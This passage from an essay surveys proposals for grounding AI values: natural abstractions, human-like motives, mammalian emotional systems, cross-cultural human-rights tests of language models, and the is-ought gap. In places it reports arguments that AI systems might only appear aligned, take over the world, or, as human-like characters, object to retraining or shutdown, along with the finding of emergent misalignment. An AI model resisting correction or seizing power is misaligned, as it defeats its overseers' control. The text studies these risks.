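For this to work, the ratings must be good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how the raters choose. If these two explanations of the ratings disagree about one comparison in fifty, a set of 100 comparisons contains about two such cases, which look like carelessness. A million contain about 20,000, and a capable system would learn the pattern. Wentworth accepts that there may be no amount of noise that meets both conditions. He gives this stage a 10–20% chance if the first stage succeeds. Multiplying that by his estimate for the first stage gives 7–14%, which fits his overall figure. For the long run, when one system has to help align the next, he suggests perhaps half of that. He thinks the most likely failure is that developers will keep whichever systems appear to behave well, and so select for the appearance of good behavior.

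Later evidence gives the argument some support. The directions for particular values in base models suggest that prediction alone can produce fairly simple representations of those values. The leanings that reward models inherit suggest that later training builds on concepts learned in pretraining. But reward models built on Llama and Gemma inherited different leanings. A single natural concept of human values should have produced similar leanings in both, unless the models share most of their values and differ only in emphasis.

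The step from trees to values is the weakest part of the argument. People care about things that are natural categories, such as children, food and other people, but what they want for those things may not form a natural category. For example, a shepherd and a wolf both need the concept of a sheep, so even a perfect grasp of that concept would not determine whether a system protects sheep or eats them.

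A forum post, *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?*, defends the step for language models. It argues that a model could hardly predict the text of the internet without concepts such as betrayal, autonomy and fairness, because so much of what people write is about them. This is persuasive for each concept separately, even though, as the post concedes, fairness has no clear definition. But a system also has to weigh fairness against loyalty before it can act, and it can have both concepts without knowing how to weigh them.

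The broad concept of "human values" is less promising. A model will certainly learn it if it means whatever people say when they discuss their values, including their boasts and contradictions. If it means what people would endorse after long reflection, nobody could recognize it from ten examples, and there is little reason to think that a model would learn it by predicting text.

Wentworth's proposal also depends on which account of human nature is right, because a natural abstraction has to carry information about distant cases. If universalists are right, you can infer a lot about people anywhere from one person's values, so training has a single concept to find. If particularists are right, you can infer mostly the values of other Javanese from those of a Javanese farmer, and a good predictor would form a separate concept for each culture. Later training would then select whichever concept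 best fitted the raters' choices. If the intermediate account is right, the system would find a shared structure, but the priorities would still come from the ratings.

### How human-like safe motives have to be

Wentworth's best case is a system that pursues human values themselves. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), argues that a safe system may need much less. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligent system with such drives would take over the world and make it worthless to people.

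Carlsmith first questions whether the drives will be so strange. During pretraining, before anyone trains it to be an assistant, a model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness. He contrasts this with evolution, the comparison Yudkowsky and Soares favour. Natural selection could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of doing so. A language model has the relevant concepts early, so they are more likely to shape its motives. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand honesty without caring about it, and that researchers' reports of human-like concepts inside models are a biased sample. On balance, he still finds it plausible that the motives of current systems are quite alien.

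His main argument is that alien motives can be safe. An AI running the world would need almost exactly the right values, because even a slightly wrong goal could have terrible results when pursued with enormous power. Developers can aim instead for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power or resist being shut down. These refusals depend much less on what the system wants for the distant future than on what it thinks of the action itself. An honest person, for example, refuses to tell a lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later.

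Motives of this kind leave more room for error. In a December 2025 talk on the same subject, Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who is "shmonest", following a rule slightly different from honesty. This person would refuse to make a slightly different set of statements, but would not obviously be dangerous. Carlsmith also points to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for many uses even though a picture of a gorilla can be altered to make them mistake it for a school bus.

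Carlsmith describes limits to the argument. A system with a long-term goal may look for a harmful strategy that its rules do not quite forbid. Strange motives also make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new situation. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people, and he wants developers to stop doing so as soon as they can.

Under Carlsmith's approach, a system has to share less of human nature, but it still has to understand people. An assistant can plan a devout farmer's harvest without being devout, but it must know that he will not work on the holy day. It also needs some idea of harm to decide which instructions to refuse, and people differ over what is harmful or wrong. Many residents of Bhubaneswar, for example, would say that a fish recipe could help a widow do wrong, because they believe widows should not eat fish.

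New situations will make these differences more important. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that people will have to extend, and sometimes revise, their concepts and practices for a world that AI has changed, as when a meat-eater decides that eating meat is wrong. Two societies that apply a concept the same way today might extend it differently, and nobody could tell this in advance from any record of how they have used it so far.

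In the talk, Carlsmith also outlines a view on which assistants are more human-like than he otherwise assumes. A base model can continue a text in the voice of many kinds of person, and post-training may work by bringing out one of these characters. He mentions emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write bad code starts to behave badly in other ways, as if the training had brought out the sort of person who would write such code. He considers the evidence unclear, but thinks researchers could test the idea.

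A human-like character might be easier to make virtuous, because human writing contains many examples of virtue. But developers want a system to accept being retrained or shut down, and a character modelled on people might object, as a person in its position would have good reason to do.

After post-training, OpenAI's models shifted towards liberal, well-educated opinion, and many assistants' answers show little variety. Both findings fit the view that post-training selects a character from the training text. Neither proves it, since repeatedly rewarding the same kind of answer could also reduce variety. If post-training does select a character, it can choose only from those in the text. A developer who wanted the assistant to speak as a devout farmer might instead get the farmer portrayed in a comedian's joke about farmers.

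### Emotions that people share with other mammals

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) look for a source of values much older than writing. They divide human values into those shared with other mammals, those added by human intelligence, and those added by several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the shared values, they use a list of seven emotional systems by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven.

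| System | What it does |
|---|---|
| Seeking | Drives an animal to explore and to look for food or safety |
| Rage | Directs it against a specific threat |
| Fear | Makes it freeze, and later flee |
| Lust | Produces courtship and mating |
| Care | Produces tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones |
| Panic and grief | Causes distress at separation, which drives animals to form bonds |
| Play | Helps the young to make friends and practise skills |

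Much of the circuitry for these systems lies below the cortex, in brain regions that differ less between mammals than the cortex does. Sarma and Hay suggest that an AI system that learns human values from behaviour should start with the list of these brain systems. The list would give it a better first guess, so it would need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

They illustrate the danger with a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious but does not understand what the pet means to the family. A better starting point would help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot sees the children stroke the cat, which is ten times as likely if the family loves the animal as if it does not. A robot that began with a 1% probability that people love their cats would raise it to only 9%. A robot that expected mammals to form attachments, and so began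 at 90%, would reach 99%.

The list therefore supplies an assumption about what people are likely to want, which is part of what Armstrong and Mindermann proved behaviour cannot supply. It does not show which of people's actions are mistakes.

Sarma and Hay give text an important role. In a thought experiment, they imagine a system with these mammalian foundations that studies all digitized literature and film, along with internet news. They expect it to gradually build a subtler picture of human society. The system would learn from text how people in a given place express care or grief, but it would not need text to learn that people care and grieve.

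Sarma and Hay also hope that a very capable system would find common ground between cultures. They suggest that cultures whose values seem to conflict may hold compatible values but have taken opposing positions based on them. In the same way, if one friend insists on an Indian restaurant and another on an Italian one, the first may really want spice and the second noodles, and a Thai restaurant would suit both.

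This proposal is strongly universalist. Geertz, who thought that the human brain depends on culture, would probably object to treating culture as a layer on top of it. Sarma and Hay describe some cultural values as the result of incidental history, and suggest that an advanced system might find certain traditional behaviours unnecessary once it had solved problems such as food production. It might conclude that the farmer's holy day was one of these and offer him an equally restful day when no rain was expected, but the farmer would say that it had misunderstood the purpose of the holy day.

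The list also has nothing that corresponds directly to fairness or returning favours, motives that matter a great deal in human societies. Both are among the seven rules that Curry and his colleagues looked for in ethnographies. Sarma and Hay could reply that human intelligence and culture produced these motives out of simpler emotions, but they do not show how.

Sarma and Hay also leave it unclear whether the system is supposed to have these emotions or only to expect them in people. They sometimes describe the list as a first guess about human values, and sometimes as the core of the system's own goals. The second reading is much more worrying, since the list includes rage. A system can use the idea of rage to understand a quarrel between neighbours without being capable of rage itself.

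*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers giving some of people's innate social and moral drives to a hypothetical future AI system designed like a brain, not to a language model. The rationale is that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like systems should be able to as well. No one yet knows how to program such drives. Knowing how would not settle which moral code the system would adopt, because people with the same innate drives have built very different societies.

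### Human rights and less Western models

Shared emotions would not settle what a developer should do when cultures disagree. Many critics of Western-leaning models want developers to make the models more representative. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested whether less Western models conflict more with human rights.

They gave five models multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, sampled answers repeatedly, and compared them with the answers of people in 66 countries. For each model, they ranked the countries by how closely their answers matched the model's. They then correlated this ranking with five others, one for each letter of WEIRD. The ranking for "educated", for example, used average years of schooling, and the one for "democratic" used a score for political rights. The least WEIRD models were BLOOM, which learned from text in 46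 languages, and Qwen, which learned largely from Chinese and English.

The researchers then used GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM to judge whether each answer violated any article of four human rights documents: the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models classified it as one. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers against the Universal Declaration by hand, with an expert to settle their disagreements, and found that the models had judged 91% of them correctly.

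The first row of this table shows the average of each model's five correlations, so a higher number means a more WEIRD model. The other rows show the percentage of each model's answers that the judges counted as violations.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to WEIRD countries | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
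| Southeast Asian declaration | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Arab Charter | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| African Charter | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

Zhou and colleagues report that BLOOM and Qwen were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. These are percentage points, and they match the comparison with GPT-4 on the Universal Declaration. GPT-3.5 is just as WEIRD as GPT-4, but Qwen's figure is almost the same as GPT-3.5's on the Universal Declaration, and BLOOM had slightly fewer violations than GPT-3.5 on all three regional charters. Llama 3, another of the more WEIRD models, did worst on two of those charters. GPT-4 did well, but its WEIRD values are not the only possible reason. It may have had better post-training, and it was also one of the judges.

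The differences are also small. The survey topics that Zhou and colleagues list contain 279 questions, so if each counted once, the largest gap on the Universal Declaration would be about ten answers. The judges' error rate of about 9% is larger than any gap on that document. Some of the answers counted as violations also describe an abuse without approving of it, as when GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections.

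Other answers are more troubling. Llama 3 and BLOOM gave answers agreeing that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. GPT-3.5, one of the more WEIRD models, also gave an answer agreeing that it is a woman's responsibility to avoid getting pregnant.

The survey data from people are stronger evidence than the comparison between models. When asked whether a man is justified in beating his wife, 91% of New Zealanders said "never", compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. A model that accurately reproduced majority opinion in every country would therefore sometimes conflict with human rights, however these five models compare.

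### Plural targets or a common charter

Smart and colleagues call recent attempts to accommodate different values the "pluralist turn" in alignment research. The case for plural targets is that a single one imposes the priorities of whoever chose it. An assistant that always ranked family and fairness the same way would give the clinic manager bad advice about her cousin in one of the two towns. Smart and colleagues also argue that values get their meaning from particular situations, so a system learns very little from the word "fairness" alone.

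They nevertheless criticise the existing pluralist work, which they think still treats values as individual preferences. Most of the papers they read studied single users, and one used groups of four or five people. The papers paid little attention to values that whole societies already practise. One of the papers also points out that developers can hardly train a new model from scratch for each person. Developers can instead describe the user's values in the instructions, but the experiments that named a country showed that this works unreliably.

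Plural targets also require someone to decide whose values form each target. If the target were the values of a country's majority, an assistant in Tajikistan would disregard the 23% who say that wife-beating is never justified. If each user set the target, a violent husband would get an assistant that agreed with him.

A common charter avoids this by setting limits that apply to every user, which protects people who are outvoted at home. The Universal Declaration is arguably more than a Western document. The United Nations adopted it in 1948, when its 58 members included African, Asian and Latin American states, and the regional charters repeat many of its principles. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving models such principles through Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written list of them. They expect this to resolve only part of the conflict between representing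 cultures and protecting rights.

The charters do not agree completely. The African Charter emphasizes collective rights, while the Southeast Asian and Arab documents give more weight to state sovereignty and local values. Governments negotiated all of them, so they are better evidence of what states were willing to sign than of what people believed. They also don't address most of what people ask an assistant. For example, the Universal Declaration gives men and women equal rights in marriage but offers no guidance on which of three sisters should look after their father.

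Developers can combine the approaches by using a charter to set outer limits and plural targets within them. People can accept the same limits without sharing all their values. For example, one person may oppose torture because God made the victim, and another because pain is bad. This arrangement fits the intermediate account well, and many particularists could accept it as a practical agreement between societies.

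Someone would still have to decide where the limits lie. The two researchers who checked the 150 answers disagreed on 12% of them, mostly on gender equality and discrimination. One question was whether a person who does not want drug addicts as neighbours is violating their rights or only stating a preference. Two people from different societies would probably have disagreed more often.

### From what people value to what a system should value

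All these proposals start from facts about people, such as what they write, how their brains work or what their governments have signed. None of these facts settles by itself what an AI system ought to value, a problem philosophers call the gap between "is" and "ought". In many past societies, for example, most people accepted slavery. A perfect record of their values would include that acceptance, but it would give us no reason to build a machine that helped to keep slaves.

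Alignment papers seem to pay little attention to this gap. Smart and colleagues had readers judge whether each paper's position was that AI should follow human values. The readers agreed only 57% of the time, barely better than chance (kappa = 0.09). Either the question was vague or the papers' positions were unclear.

Developers could instead choose principles by moral argument and use facts about people only to apply them. A developer might start from the principle that an assistant should not deceive anyone, then use data to find out which statements customers misunderstand. A system built this way would not copy the values of a cruel majority. But moral philosophers disagree about principles too, and developers will probably find the principles familiar from their own society most convincing.

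A related objection, called an evolutionary debunking argument, applies to values that come from evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to leave descendants, and a value could do that without being correct. This is a particular problem for universalist proposals, because if evolution fully explains why everyone holds a value, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. For example, Fessler and his colleagues gave an evolutionary explanation for why people judge distant wrongs more mildly. Anyone who accepts it has less reason to think that those wrongs are less bad.

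The debunking argument may prove too much, since it applies just as well to the belief that suffering is bad, which few people would give up just because evolution explains it. Taking values from culture instead of biology does not avoid the problem, because cultural values also have causes unrelated to their truth, such as conquest and censorship. The critic's own principles also come from a mind shaped by evolution and culture. The argument is more useful for questioning particular values than for rejecting all of them.

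A developer can also reply that an assistant can serve people well without having the correct values. A good host asks what a guest eats without checking that the diet is justified. On this view, people's values matter to the assistant because they belong to the people it serves. This is itself a moral claim about respecting other people's choices, and it gives less guidance when one person's choices harm another, as the violent husband's do.

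Finally, human values include standards for criticizing values. Text from slave-owning societies records the arguments that persuaded some people to oppose slavery, as well as the opinions of those who accepted it. A system that learned how people revise their values might be able to help them revise them further, which is close to what Carlsmith wants from human-like philosophy. But styles of moral argument also vary with time and culture. If a model were trained only on classical Chinese from before 1840, its arguments for reform would probably appeal to the sages, while those from a model trained on today's web would be more likely to appeal to rights.
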